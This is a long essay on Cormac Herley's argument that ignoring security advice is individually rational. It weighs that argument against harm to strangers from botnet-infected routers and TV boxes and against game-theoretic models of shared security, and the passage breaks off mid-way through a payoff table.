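# When Individually Rational Neglect of Security Produces Collective Insecurity

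## The argument that ignoring security advice is rational

Security advice is the guidance that governments, banks and software companies give ordinary people on protecting their computers, phones and online accounts. Much of it is to use long passwords, choose a different one for every account and never share them. Advisers also tell people to install patches, the corrections a software maker issues after someone finds a flaw in its product. Until the owner installs the patch, an attacker who knows the flaw can use it to break in. Another common warning is about phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank or a shop, by email or on a fake website, to trick customers into handing over their passwords.

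Specialists disagree about which security advice to give people. CyberScoop reported on an open letter in which more than 80 security professionals asked advisers to stop warning about QR codes and public charging ports. They wanted the advice to focus on updates, password managers and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code on a phone). Following even this short list takes time, and many people skip it.

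*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that people ignore security advice because the effort of following it is worth more to them than the losses it would prevent. The more usual explanations are that people are lazy or that the tools are too hard to use. On Herley's view, ignoring the advice is rational in the economist's sense: no other choice would leave people better off on average, given what they want and can expect to happen. Calling a choice rational in this sense is not praise, because the choice can still be selfish or hurt people who had no part in it.

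Rational neglect is skipping a precaution because, for the person deciding, the burden outweighs the expected loss it would prevent. Critics have raised three main objections to Herley's account: infected machines harm strangers as well as their owners, people are bad at judging rare and severe losses, and choices that make sense individually can together make the network insecure for everyone.

### Five premises

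Herley does not set the argument out as a list, but it needs five premises, and each has its own critics.

1. **Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in effort, every day.** People who want devices to update themselves reject this one: the effort mostly disappears if a manufacturer or an internet provider does the work.
2. **The benefit cannot exceed the losses of the few who become victims.** Critics reply that the number of victims depends on what everybody else does, and that one shared flaw can make victims of a great many people at once.
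3. **Banks refund most of those losses.** A refund moves a loss to somebody else without removing it, and the law that decides who pays could decide otherwise.
4. **Users judge the danger about as well as experts do.** The objection about rare, severe losses is aimed here.
5. **The losses counted are all the losses that matter.** Harm to strangers contradicts this directly.

Herley's premise that security advice takes considerable effort to follow still holds. When he wrote, the US government had 51 tips for home users, each at least a page long. More recently, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, watched 28 people in the Netherlands try to apply two standard pieces of official advice to bestselling smart devices. Checking whether a device was up to date took 5 minutes 29 seconds on average. Only 38 of the 84 attempts established whether the device's own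 software was up to date. In another 19, the participant updated the phone app that controls the device and wrongly concluded that this was enough. This was a small laboratory study of people using unfamiliar devices, and a second check would presumably be faster. But the participants also had an advantage over people at home, because they had set aside the time and had nothing else to do.

As evidence that fraud victims get their money back, Herley cites American banks that promised to cover all money taken without the customer's authorisation. He also cites a federal rule that caps a customer's liability at $50, even if the customer was careless, provided they report the loss within two days. This protection depends on the law. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe how British banks for a long time got away with insisting that their cash machines were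 secure, so a customer who complained had to be mistaken or lying. A refund also doesn't make up for the hours a victim spends on the phone to the bank, and Herley's own figures depend mostly on those hours.

Herley's case for trusting users' judgement rests largely on criticism of the experts. He points out that nobody could say what share of users lost an account because a password was weak, or because they had written it down. Specialists who talk about worst cases without knowing how often they happen are poorly placed to tell users that they have miscalculated. In *More is Not the Answer*, Herley (2016) later argued more weakly that users may be wrong about costs and benefits, but that this "hardly matters", because nobody can force them to comply and so the decision is theirs. That is reasonable advice for people who design security campaigns, but it gives up much of the original claim,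 because someone who skips a precaution after misjudging the danger is behaving predictably but not rationally.

The same essay comes close to stating the last premise. Among consumers, Herley writes, users both bear the burden of security measures and receive the benefit. A reader had already disputed this in a comment under Shostack + Friends Blog's *Rational Ignorance* (2009). The reader argued that attackers were breaking into computers to build botnets (large sets of machines under one outsider's command) and using them against other systems, which made neglect "genuinely irresponsible" where it had once been merely foolish.

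### The condition and two worked figures

The core of the argument is one inequality. Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and costs each victim an amount *H*, in money or in time. Following some piece of advice lowers the chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*. The advice is then worth following only if

cost of following it < Δ*p* · *H*

that is, only if the effort is smaller than the fall in the chance of harm times the size of the harm. Herley's complaint is that advisers usually apply a much lower standard, under which any advice that reduces risk at all counts as good advice.

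Advice cannot prevent more harm than an attack causes, so Δ*p* is at most *p*, and the benefit of any precaution against that attack is at most *p* · *H*. This makes it possible to reject some advice without knowing how well it works. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that prevented the attack completely would be worth following only if it took no more than 0.98 seconds a day. At the average speed van Harten and colleagues recorded, checking one device once takes nearly all of those six minutes.

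Herley's best-known figure concerns phishing. Advisers tell people to read web addresses closely, because a fake site's address may differ from the real one by a single character. Herley takes an estimate that phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and again assumes that each victim loses 10 hours, which averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Reading addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss from phishing. Valuing time at twice the minimum wage, he calculates that for 180 million American adults online, the minute a day would cost $15.9 billion a year, while the clean-up costs $96 million.

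The figure of 164 assumes that users spend a minute a day reading addresses, which nobody measured. One reader, commenting under Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), reported needing to inspect an address only once every three or four months, and for much less than a minute. That is at most four minutes a year, less than twice the clean-up time. At four minutes, the advice would still fail Herley's condition, but by far less. It would pass if phishing caught more than about 0.67% of users a year, compared with Herley's estimate of 0.37%, and if reading addresses stopped all of it.

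The same reader had a deeper complaint, that the observed rate of 0.37% understates what the precaution prevents because some people already take care. If nobody did, phishing would be more profitable and there would be more of it. Another commenter answered that Herley starts from the fact that users ignore the advice, so the rate without any precautions would be nearly the same. Neither had data. For a minute a day to break even, however, about 61% of users would have to fall for phishing every year, and nobody in the exchange suggested a rate anywhere near that. The complaint therefore fails for a precaution that takes a minute a day, though it is serious for one that takes a few minutes a year.

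One of the paper's minor figures is wrong. Herley concludes that hypothetical advice that halves the risk of phishing must take less than 0.36 seconds a day, but that is the limit for advice that removes the risk entirely. The correct limit for halving the risk is 0.18 seconds, which favours Herley's argument.

The paper's two other cases are passwords and certificate errors. Herley estimates that using a different password for every account would multiply the number a typical user must remember by 3.9, while protecting against a fairly narrow set of thefts. He found no evidence that certificate errors, the warnings a browser shows when it cannot confirm a site's identity, had ever protected a user from harm.

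### The private test and the social test

The inequality can serve as a private or a social test, depending on whose costs and losses are counted. The private test compares a precaution's cost with the expected loss it saves the person who takes it, which predicts what a self-interested person will do. The social test makes the same comparison but counts everyone's costs and losses, including strangers', and bears on whether people as a whole would be better off if the precaution were taken.

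A choice can be rational for an individual but bad for the group when it causes external harm, which is loss that falls on people other than the one choosing. Economists call this a negative externality, and the standard example is pollution. Anderson and Moore, in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), compare someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet with someone who burns a coal fire, because neither bears all the harm they cause.

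Some invented numbers show the gap. A precaution takes $5 worth of effort a year and lowers the chance of infection by one percentage point. An infection costs the owner $200 and costs strangers $1,000. The owner would be spending $5 to save $2, and sensibly declines. Counting everyone, the same $5 saves $12. In general, if each infection costs strangers an amount *E*, neglect is privately rational and socially harmful whenever

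Δ*p* · *H* < cost < Δ*p* · (*H* + *E*)

If *E* is zero and users are similar, the social test is the private test multiplied by the number of users, so the two always agree. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the losses counted are all the losses that matter.

Economists had made the point about computer security well before Herley. Anderson and Moore recount Hal Varian's observation, published in 2000, that a rational consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk but might not spend it to stop an attack on someone else. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, warns that externalities may likewise lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in security, compared with the level that would be best for society.

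Counting losses to others does not justify unlimited precautions, however. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended a standard model of a firm's security spending to include harm to others. In their model, the socially optimal spending rises by at most 37% of the expected external loss. Herley's point that the burden of precautions must be weighed against the losses they prevent still holds when those losses include harm to others.

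Herley moves between the individual and social tests without saying so. He begins with the individual, who performs "an implicit cost/benefit calculation" before deciding whether to comply. A few paragraphs later he says this is hard to work out for one person and switches to totals for all users. These totals cover only users' effort and the direct losses from the crime, so they fall short of a full social test. His table of who bears the burden of online fraud lists attackers, banks, victims and users who escape, but not strangers harmed through someone else's infected machine. He then combines the two tests when he says that advice that fails his condition "does more harm than good and is destined to be ignored". The first claim is about the effect on everyone, while the second depends on what each person stands to lose.

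Refunds show why it matters whether the test is private or social. Herley says that if the bank covers a phishing loss in full, the user saves no money by avoiding phishing. That is correct as a private test, but a social test would also count the bank's loss. Herley then supposes instead that users bear all the losses, and the result barely changes. Annual US phishing losses of about $60 million come to 33 cents per person online, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage.

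For phishing, moving from one test to the other introduces little error, because most of the loss stays with the customer and the bank. The same is true of certificate warnings and, for the most part, passwords. But the paper does not work through the case of patching, where an owner's neglect most obviously harms other people. A result about reading web addresses can't be applied to patching without separately estimating those people's losses.

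### What Herley means by "externalities"

The paper's title obscures this, because readers who know the usual meaning of "externalities" will expect a paper about harm to others. Herley defines them as indirect costs that the criminal does not bear. His example is spam, where the value of recipients' wasted time can far exceed the sender's takings. By that definition, almost everything except the stolen money is an externality, including the hours a victim spends clearing up and the effort everyone else puts into following advice. In *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, a profile published by Microsoft, Gantenbein likewise explains the externalities as costs, such as users' time, that security experts treat as free.

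Calling users' effort an externality is defensible if the criminal's choice is the one under study. It is confusing when the subject is the user's choice, because the effort of protecting my own account falls on me. The critic on Schneier's blog objected that several of Herley's externalities were "simple, direct costs". Van Harten and colleagues use the word more carefully when they call users' effort "an externality of the advice", because the adviser chooses to issue the instruction and spends no time following it.

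Herley also uses the overgrazed village pasture, the standard example of individuals ruining a shared resource. In his version, the pasture is users' attention, and security advisers overgraze it by each adding one more reasonable-sounding demand. Writers who worry about infected machines would instead treat the network as the pasture and careless users as the ones overgrazing it, and both accounts can be true at once.

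### What the paper does not claim

Herley considers much security advice, "or even most of it", beneficial, and thinks people are better off with strong passwords than with weak ones. By a benefit he means a reduction in risk before subtracting the effort of following the advice, so this is consistent with his complaint that advice can do more harm than good. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018), an experimental study of whether people's security choices are rational, attributes nearly the opposite view to him, that security is "never" better for the end user. Herley adds in a note at the end of his paper that nobody should take it as encouragement to ignore security policies or advice. In the discussion on Shostack's blog, he called the paper "just an initial stab" at showing that the bargain offered to users was a bad one.

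He also thought the conclusion was good news, because people who rationally reject advice that isn't worth the effort may follow better advice, while irrational people might not. His proposals follow from the inequality: find out how many people each attack actually harms, aim training at those most at risk, rank the advice by importance, and withdraw any that is no longer worth the effort. The Hacklore Newsletter, part of the same campaign as the open letter on outdated advice, goes further. It argues that when a website is open to interception, its operator should fix its systems, rather than millions of people having to change their habits.

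## Harm to strangers from infected home devices

When Herley wrote in 2009, the infected machines that harmed strangers were usually PCs. In the largest recent botnets, they are more likely to be routers, security cameras or TV boxes, and few owners think of these as computers that need looking after.

### How a device joins a botnet

A router or camera usually joins a botnet through an automated break-in. The botnet's operators run software that continuously scans the internet for devices with a weakness, such as an unchanged factory password or outdated firmware (the device's built-in software). Aisuru, the botnet behind a series of record attacks in 2025, recruits devices this way, according to journalist Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2025).

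ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), a Japanese reprint of an analysis by the security company Fortinet, describes how a newer botnet called Evooo1Bot takes over a device. The attacker exploits a flaw by sending a request that makes the device download a short script. The script then downloads and runs the version of the malware that fits the device's processor. The infected device can then flood targets with traffic, relay strangers' connections, guess passwords on other machines and collect login details that pass through it.

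The malware must also find the server that will send its orders. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks, reports in its briefing *Aisuru botnet* (2025) that Aisuru's malware looks up the server in the internet's public directory of names. The operators can therefore move to a new server by editing one entry. After the lookup, the device reports its own address to the server and waits for orders.

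Operators often rent the devices out to other criminals. In a denial-of-service attack, thousands of devices send junk traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its users. Spammers use botnets because the messages come from so many home addresses that a mail provider can't stop them by blocking a few. Infected devices can also serve as residential proxies, which are home connections that strangers pay to send their traffic through. If a bank checks where its customers log in from, a thief on another continent can use a proxy to appear to be logging in from an ordinary household.

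TV boxes can become part of a botnet without any break-in. According to CGU (2025), a briefing from Claremont Graduate University, the malware for a botnet called BadBox 2.0 was either on the box when it left the factory, downloaded when the box was first switched on, or installed by the owner with an app from an unofficial store. BadBox 2.0 reached more than 10 million devices, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025).

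Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) looks at one such product, the Superbox, which big American retailers stocked at around $400. People buy it to get more than 2,200 channels and streaming services without a subscription, but they must first replace Google's app store with an unofficial one. The apps work, but they also turn the household's connection into a residential proxy.

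One infected device can let attackers reach others on the same home network. A router normally blocks unsolicited connections from outside, which protects the devices behind it. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes how a botnet called Kimwolf bypassed this protection by exploiting a flaw in residential proxy services. Its operators entered through the proxy software on one device and infected other Android devices on the network.

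Owners may not notice the infection because the device keeps working. Aisuru's malware renames itself to look like a routine system process, and Cloudflare found that its floods stay at full strength for only 30 to 70 seconds. Proxy traffic is even easier to miss. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, found no way for an ordinary user to confirm that strangers were renting their connection.

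Some owners do notice when a device is infected. A reader commenting on Krebs on Security's Aisuru report said that after attackers took over a router in 2024, the internet was barely usable for 20 seconds every two or three minutes. Owners can also suffer worse than a slow connection, since some operators have taken screenshots and account details from infected TV boxes. Treating the owner's loss as zero is a simplification, though probably a fair one for most routers.

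### The scale since 2025

In October 2025, Krebs on Security put the size of the Aisuru botnet at about 300,000 devices. On 6 October its operators sent 29.6 terabits of traffic per second at a server built to measure such attacks. Hardly anyone noticed, because the attack lasted only a few seconds and hit a server meant to receive it. Two days later they sent more than 15 terabits per second at TCPShield, a service that protects over 50,000 Minecraft servers. TCPShield's network supplier, whose connections in Miami had been congested for weeks, then dropped TCPShield as a customer.

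Infected devices may also harm other customers of the same internet provider. Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the company that now protects TCPShield, said so much traffic was leaving American internet providers that service was getting worse for customers with clean devices. Comcast, one of the providers named, replied that it was handling the traffic with no impact on its network. Robert Coelho, who has spent years defending game servers, estimated that a defender now needed to spend at least $1 million a month on network capacity alone.

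The record has since risen to 31.4 terabits per second, in an attack that lasted 35 seconds. The Hacker News dates the attack to November 2025 and attributes it to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets, which by then had taken over more than two million Android devices, mostly off-brand TVs. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against these two botnets and two others. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four had infected more than three million devices and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some of which cost the victim tens of thousands of dollars.

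On 2 November 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) announced that the company and its partners had dismantled a network of more than 1.3 million TV boxes the week before. Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately built the malware into the boxes and sold criminals access. Google expects the same action to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other infected devices.

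The newest figures on floods are mixed. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in July to September 2026, down from 805 in the previous quarter, and suggests that the March operation may be the reason. If so, the effect was delayed, because these attacks had increased more than sixfold in the quarter right after the operation. Smaller attacks are still increasing, and the total for all sizes was 18.2 million, about three times as many as in the same quarter of 2025.

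All these device counts are rough. Cloudflare's briefing gives about 500,000 for Aisuru alone, while *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) gives one to four million. Akamai (2026), another company that defends against such attacks, gives the same range for Aisuru and Kimwolf combined. These differences greatly affect any estimate of harm per device.

### Adding strangers' losses to the condition

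When strangers' losses are counted, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than Δ*p* · (*H* + *E*), where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of infection, *H* is the owner's loss, and *E* is the loss to strangers.

Suppose a router is already part of the Aisuru botnet. The numbers here are illustrative, though some start from the estimates above. Cleaning the router takes half an hour, which is worth $7.25 at Herley's figure of twice the minimum wage, $14.50 an hour. The owner has noticed nothing, so *H* is close to zero and the precaution fails the private test. To estimate *E*, suppose a single defender spends $1 million a month on capacity. Divided among 300,000 devices, that $12 million a year comes to $40 per device. If cleaning the router keeps it out of the botnet for a year, Δ*p* is 1, and $7.25 of effort saves strangers $40.

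The result depends heavily on the number of devices and defenders. With four million devices and the same single defender, the share is $3 and cleaning is no longer worth it. The break-even point is about 1.7 million devices, well within the range of published estimates. But many companies pay for this kind of capacity, and ten such defenders would make the share ten times larger. The $40 also excludes harm to the victims of successful attacks.

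Δ*p* may also be far below 1. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the security company Netscout, told Krebs on Security that devices which owners reboot and clean generally get reinfected within minutes of going back online. Rebooting alone therefore achieves almost nothing, and the owner also has to spend part of the half hour installing a patch or setting a new password that shuts the attacker out. At $40 a device, the work pays for itself if the router stays clean for at least 66 days of the year.

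A bigger problem is that the example assumes the owner knows the router is infected, when most owners would have to check. The Dutch participants whom van Harten and colleagues observed took about five and a half minutes to check whether one device was up to date, which is $1.33 worth of time. Finding and cleaning one infected device would save $32.75 after the cost of the cleaning. Even if a check like this always exposed an infection, checking would be worthwhile only when more than about 4% of the devices checked were infected.

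The actual rate is probably much lower. The U.S. Department of Justice counted hundreds of thousands of infected devices in the United States across the four botnets. The country has roughly 130 million households, so that is fewer than one infected device per hundred households, and most households own several devices. At that rate, owners should clean routers they know to be infected, but telling everybody to check for infections would be a waste of effort.

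### Whether one device makes a difference

The $40 is an average share of the total harm, not the harm that one device adds. Derek Parfit explained the mistake of confusing the two in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners. A rescuer could be one of the four, or could save ten other people alone, in which case somebody else will take the fourth place. The rescuer should consider the difference the choice makes and save the ten, because the miners will survive either way and the ten will survive only if the rescuer goes to them. Counting an equal share of the hundred would wrongly favour the platform, since 25 is more than ten.

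The size of these attacks seems to weaken the case against the owner of any one infected router. A flood of 29.6 terabits per second from 300,000 devices averages about 99 megabits per second from each. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, estimates that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline, which would take only about a thousand of those devices. Cleaning one device, or even a hundred thousand, would not have saved the target.

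This reply relies on record floods, which are unusual. In the same report, Cloudflare found that nearly 97% of the attacks it measured on this part of its network stayed below 500 megabits per second, about what five devices would send at Aisuru's average rate. It also estimates that 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a server or website, so a single typical Aisuru device could nearly do it. Not all small attacks come from home devices, and many sites pay for protection. Still, the owner can't assume that the router is always one of 300,000 devices in an attack.

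The harm from a large flood may also depend more on a single device than it appears to. Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) discusses a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should therefore expect to cause one chicken's death per purchase, on average.

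Defenders' spending can work the same way. Suppose a defender buys capacity in blocks of one terabit per second. At $12 million a year for about 30 terabits per second, each block costs around $400,000 a year. A device that sends 99 megabits per second has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of making another block necessary, so its expected cost is about $40 a year, the same as the average share.

The two figures match only if the device is as likely to be near a threshold as anywhere else. In "The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism" (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that real suppliers keep slack, so an individual may have good reason to think that no threshold is close. The objection has some force here. Cloudflare has 500 terabits per second of capacity, about sixteen times the record attack, and a single router won't affect what it buys next. But smaller defenders run closer to their limits.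 The true figure for a single device might be $40 or only a few cents.

Congestion is a different sort of harm because it builds up gradually. Parfit's best-known case of this kind has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that raises every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, and together they cause agony. Parfit held that each torturer acts wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm.

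Kagan doubts that harm can grow entirely through steps too small to notice, since at some point one more step must make a difference that somebody notices. Julia Nefsky (2011) replied that no single step need make a noticeable difference. Kagan's view fits networks fairly well, because a full connection drops whole packets of data, and one more junk packet can push out a packet somebody wanted.

Parfit's torturers also know what they are doing, whereas the owner of an infected router usually doesn't know it is infected. His argument gives little reason to blame such an owner. It applies much better to someone whose internet provider has sent a warning and who decides that one more infected device can't matter.

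With residential proxies, a thief can commit an entire fraud through one home connection. SocksEscort, which sold access to infected home and office routers, offered about 8,000 of them in February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service* (2026) links its customers to the theft of $1 million in cryptocurrency from one person in New York and $700,000 from a manufacturer in Pennsylvania. If the New York thief used a single router, that router accounted for the full $1 million loss.

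The owner can often say truthfully that the thief would otherwise have picked another router, which is Parfit's point about the fourth place on the platform. The same can be true of whole networks. After disrupting a proxy network called NetNut, Google observed that proxy operators who lose devices buy capacity from their competitors. But only 2,500 of SocksEscort's routers were in the United States, so a thief who wanted an address near a particular victim might have had very few to choose from.

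### Herley's spam example

Spam is the one case where a machine's average share of the harm may be close to the harm it adds, because each message wastes its reader's time whatever other machines send. It is also where Herley's paper comes closest to counting the harm done through infected machines. He describes a campaign of 350 million messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If 1% reached an inbox and each took two seconds to deal with, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at his usual rate, or roughly ten times the spammer's sales.

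The campaign comes from *Spamalytics* (2008), in which Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet of home and office PCs. They changed the links in its spam to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Over 26 days the botnet sent almost 350 million of these messages, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. The $2,731 is the value of those attempted purchases, since the copied shop took no money. The 1% and the two seconds are Herley's assumptions.

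Herley doesn't mention that the messages went out through other people's infected computers, or that the owners' neglect helped make the campaign possible. Around 76,000 machines took part in the study, so each wasted about a minute and a half of strangers' time, worth 37 cents. At that rate, the harm would be about $5 per machine per year, slightly less than the cost of half an hour spent cleaning it. This is probably too low, because the machines could also work on other campaigns and the figure leaves out what mail providers spend on filtering. Even so, wasted reading time alone was a fairly weak reason to clean an infected PC.

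### Which advice protects whom

Official lists of security advice tend to mix precautions that protect the user with ones that mostly protect other people. Separating the two shows where Herley's test of whether a precaution is worthwhile for the user is also a good guide to whether it is worthwhile for society.

| Advice | Who gains most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different password for each account | The user, and a bank that refunds losses | One stolen password opens only one account |
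| Heed certificate warnings and check web addresses | The user and the bank | The danger is that the user gives a password to an impostor |
| Turn on a second proof of identity | The user and the bank | A stolen password is no longer enough |
| Patch a phone or laptop | Both the user and strangers | It holds the owner's files and accounts, and could also join a botnet |
| Patch a router or camera, or change its factory password | Mostly strangers | An infected device usually keeps working for its owner |
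| Disconnect an infected TV box | Mostly strangers | The same, though some malware also spies on the owner |

The sorting is imperfect. Even a password gives other people some protection, because a thief who gets into an email account can use it to defraud the owner's friends. Still, Herley's totals cover nearly everyone affected for the first three rows, but not for routers, cameras and TV boxes.

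Advisers usually present all security measures as self-protection. For routers, this is a weaker argument than protecting others, and owners who have never suffered from an old router may reasonably disbelieve it. It would be more honest to tell owners that updating a router mainly spares other people trouble, though it is uncertain how many would act on this.

### Owners who neglected nothing

The best defence of owners is that many had no effective precaution to take. The XCPE malware was already on the box when the customer bought it, and Google had certified some of the affected models. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), the manufacturer got past Google's tests by loading the malicious code only after the box's first startup. If the owner deleted the program, it reinstalled itself at the next restart. A recommendation from a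 trusted source would not have helped either. Krebs on Security reports that one affected brand became popular after a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers endorsed it.

Aisuru's victims include people in a similar position. Its operators have long been rumoured to use flaws that manufacturers don't yet know about and so haven't patched. The Chinese security company XLab also reported, citing unnamed sources, that in April 2025 the operators took over a server that the router maker Totolink used to distribute updates. If so, some owners infected their routers by following the standard advice to update. The reader whose router kept cutting out had the latest firmware and a strong password, but the attackers still got in repeatedly.

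For these owners, Δ*p* in the condition was zero or close to it. Zero times a large *E* is still zero, so a useless precaution isn't worthwhile however much harm strangers suffer. The objection about external harm therefore applies only to owners who had a precaution that worked.

Many home devices still have known flaws that their owners have not fixed. ASCII.jp lists ten flaws that Fortinet saw attackers use to spread Evooo1Bot. Their catalogue numbers run from 2007 to 2025, and several affect home routers from Netgear, Tenda and D-Link. Attackers would not bother with a flaw from 2016 if every owner had fixed it. For some old models, however, the manufacturer may no longer supply patches, so the owner would have to buy a new router, which is a much greater burden than spending half an hour on an update.

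Superbox buyers are somewhere in between. They didn't know they were renting out their connection, but they removed Google's app store to get paid channels for free, which might have made a cautious person suspicious. The published counts of Aisuru and Kimwolf combine all infected devices, so we can't tell from them how many owners could have prevented the infection.

An owner who later learns about an infection does have a choice, though it may be expensive. By 8 November 2026 the anoni.net community had found no official removal steps for the XCPE malware, and researchers were advising owners to disconnect infected boxes and replace them. Replacing a $400 box would cost ten times the $40 a year in the example above. Unplugging the box without replacing it costs no money, but the owner can no longer use it to watch television.

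## How sensible individual choices produce an insecure network

So far, Δ*p*, the fall in the chance of harm, has been a fixed number in the condition for a worthwhile precaution, but in practice it often depends on what other people do. Someone who secures a computer on an office network gains a lot if every other computer there is secure, but very little if an attacker can get in through another one. Whether a precaution is worthwhile for one person can therefore depend on what everyone else has decided.

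External harm is a reason to expect too few precautions, but it doesn't by itself determine whether everybody or only some people will neglect security, or whether a careful minority could change the others' minds. Economists study these questions with game theory, and they usually predict a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice, though everyone may still prefer a different equilibrium.

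### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses city walls to distinguish three ways a group's security can depend on its members. If the city has one wall and its overall strength matters, security depends on the builders' total effort. If attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, security depends on the smallest effort, the weakest link. If the city has several walls and attackers must get past the highest, security depends only on the best single effort. Varian takes the three cases from a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer.

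Suppose 100 identical people share a system that works with probability 1 − e^(−*F*), where *F* is the effort that determines its reliability. With no effort the system always fails, and each extra unit of *F* cuts the chance of failure by about 63%. Each person gains 10 if the system works and loses 1 for every unit of effort they make.

Under total effort, *F* is the sum of what everyone puts in. A person who adds a little effort gains 10 · e^(−*F*) per unit and pays 1, so people stop contributing when

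10 · e^(−*F*) = 1, which gives *F* = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

The system then fails 10% of the time. But extra effort benefits all 100 people, so the group as a whole should continue until

1,000 · e^(−*F*) = 1, which gives *F* = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9

At that level the system fails only 0.1% of the time. If everyone shared the extra effort equally, it would cost each person less than 0.05 and each would gain 0.99. Nobody makes the effort alone, because the first extra unit costs the person who makes it 1 and returns only 0.63.

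This is free riding, or benefiting from other people's effort without contributing. Varian shows that when people differ, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. If one of the 100 valued the system at 20, that person would put in 3 units and the other 99 would do nothing. The person doing the work might not be the one who could do it at the lowest cost. Adding more identical people doesn't help, since the equilibrium stays at 2.3 while the best level for the group keeps rising.

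Under weakest link, *F* is the smallest effort anyone makes, so everyone has to raise their effort together to increase it. One more unit of *F* now costs the group 100 instead of 1. The group should stop when 1,000 · e^(−*F*) = 100, which again gives *F* ≈ 2.3. An individual who expects everyone else to match them would choose the same level. The best equilibrium is therefore also the best outcome for the group, even though the system still fails 10% of the time.

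So neglect is sometimes the right choice for the group too. Under weakest link, if all 100 people raised their effort to 6.9, failures would become a hundred times rarer, but each person's net benefit would fall from 6.7 to 3.1. The failure rate alone doesn't show whether people are doing too little, because accepting a 10% rate is a serious mistake under total effort but the right choice under weakest link.

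The weakest-link case also has worse equilibria. If nobody else makes an effort, one person's effort is wasted, so it is stable for everyone to do nothing, and the system then always fails. Any shared level of effort between 0 and 2.3 is stable for the same reason. Varian thinks people will probably settle on the best equilibrium, because they all prefer it. He also shows that it is the only one that survives when two people act in turn and the second can see what the first did. This result is less reassuring for thousands of strangers who can't see each other's security settings.

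The agreement between individual and group also depends on everyone finding effort equally burdensome. Suppose one of the 100 people finds it five times as burdensome as the others do. That person stops at an effort of about 0.7, and the others gain nothing by going further. The system then fails half the time even in the best equilibrium, compared with about 10.4% of the time in the best outcome for the group. Moving to that outcome would leave this person worse off by 3.9 but each of the others better off by 2.4, so the others could easily compensate this person and still benefit. Helping the person who finds security hardest would do far more good here than urging the other 99 to try harder.

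When only the best effort counts, the failure rates are the same as under total effort, 10% in equilibrium and 0.1% at the optimum. One person does the work in both, but the group must also decide who that should be.

### Protection that depends on a neighbour

In Varian's cases, everyone shares one system that either works or fails. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies parties who each suffer their own losses but can pass harm to each other. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags for bombs. Screening doesn't make the airline safe, because a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

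Heal and Kunreuther, in *Game Theory and Interdependencies*, illustrate this with the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103. By their account, terrorists checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. It passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection because both airports assumed somebody had inspected it in Malta.

In the simplest version of the game, two identical parties each decide whether to pay *c* for protection. An unprotected party has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* that originates with itself, and a probability *q* of passing harm to the other party. Paying *c* prevents losses that originate with the party itself, but doesn't stop harm passed on by the other party.

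Kunreuther and Heal at one point describe *q* as the chance that an airline transfers a dangerous bag it has already accepted, but their formulas use it as the overall chance that harm comes from the other party. One line of their paper also reverses the limits of the range in which two equilibria exist. The correct range is *pL*(1 − *q*) < *c* < *pL*.

Heal and Kunreuther's example sets *p* at 0.2, *q* at 0.1 and *L* at 1,000. My expected cost then depends on both our choices:

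| | The other party protects | The other party doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **I protect** | *c* | *c* + 100 |
| **I don't** | 200 | 280 |

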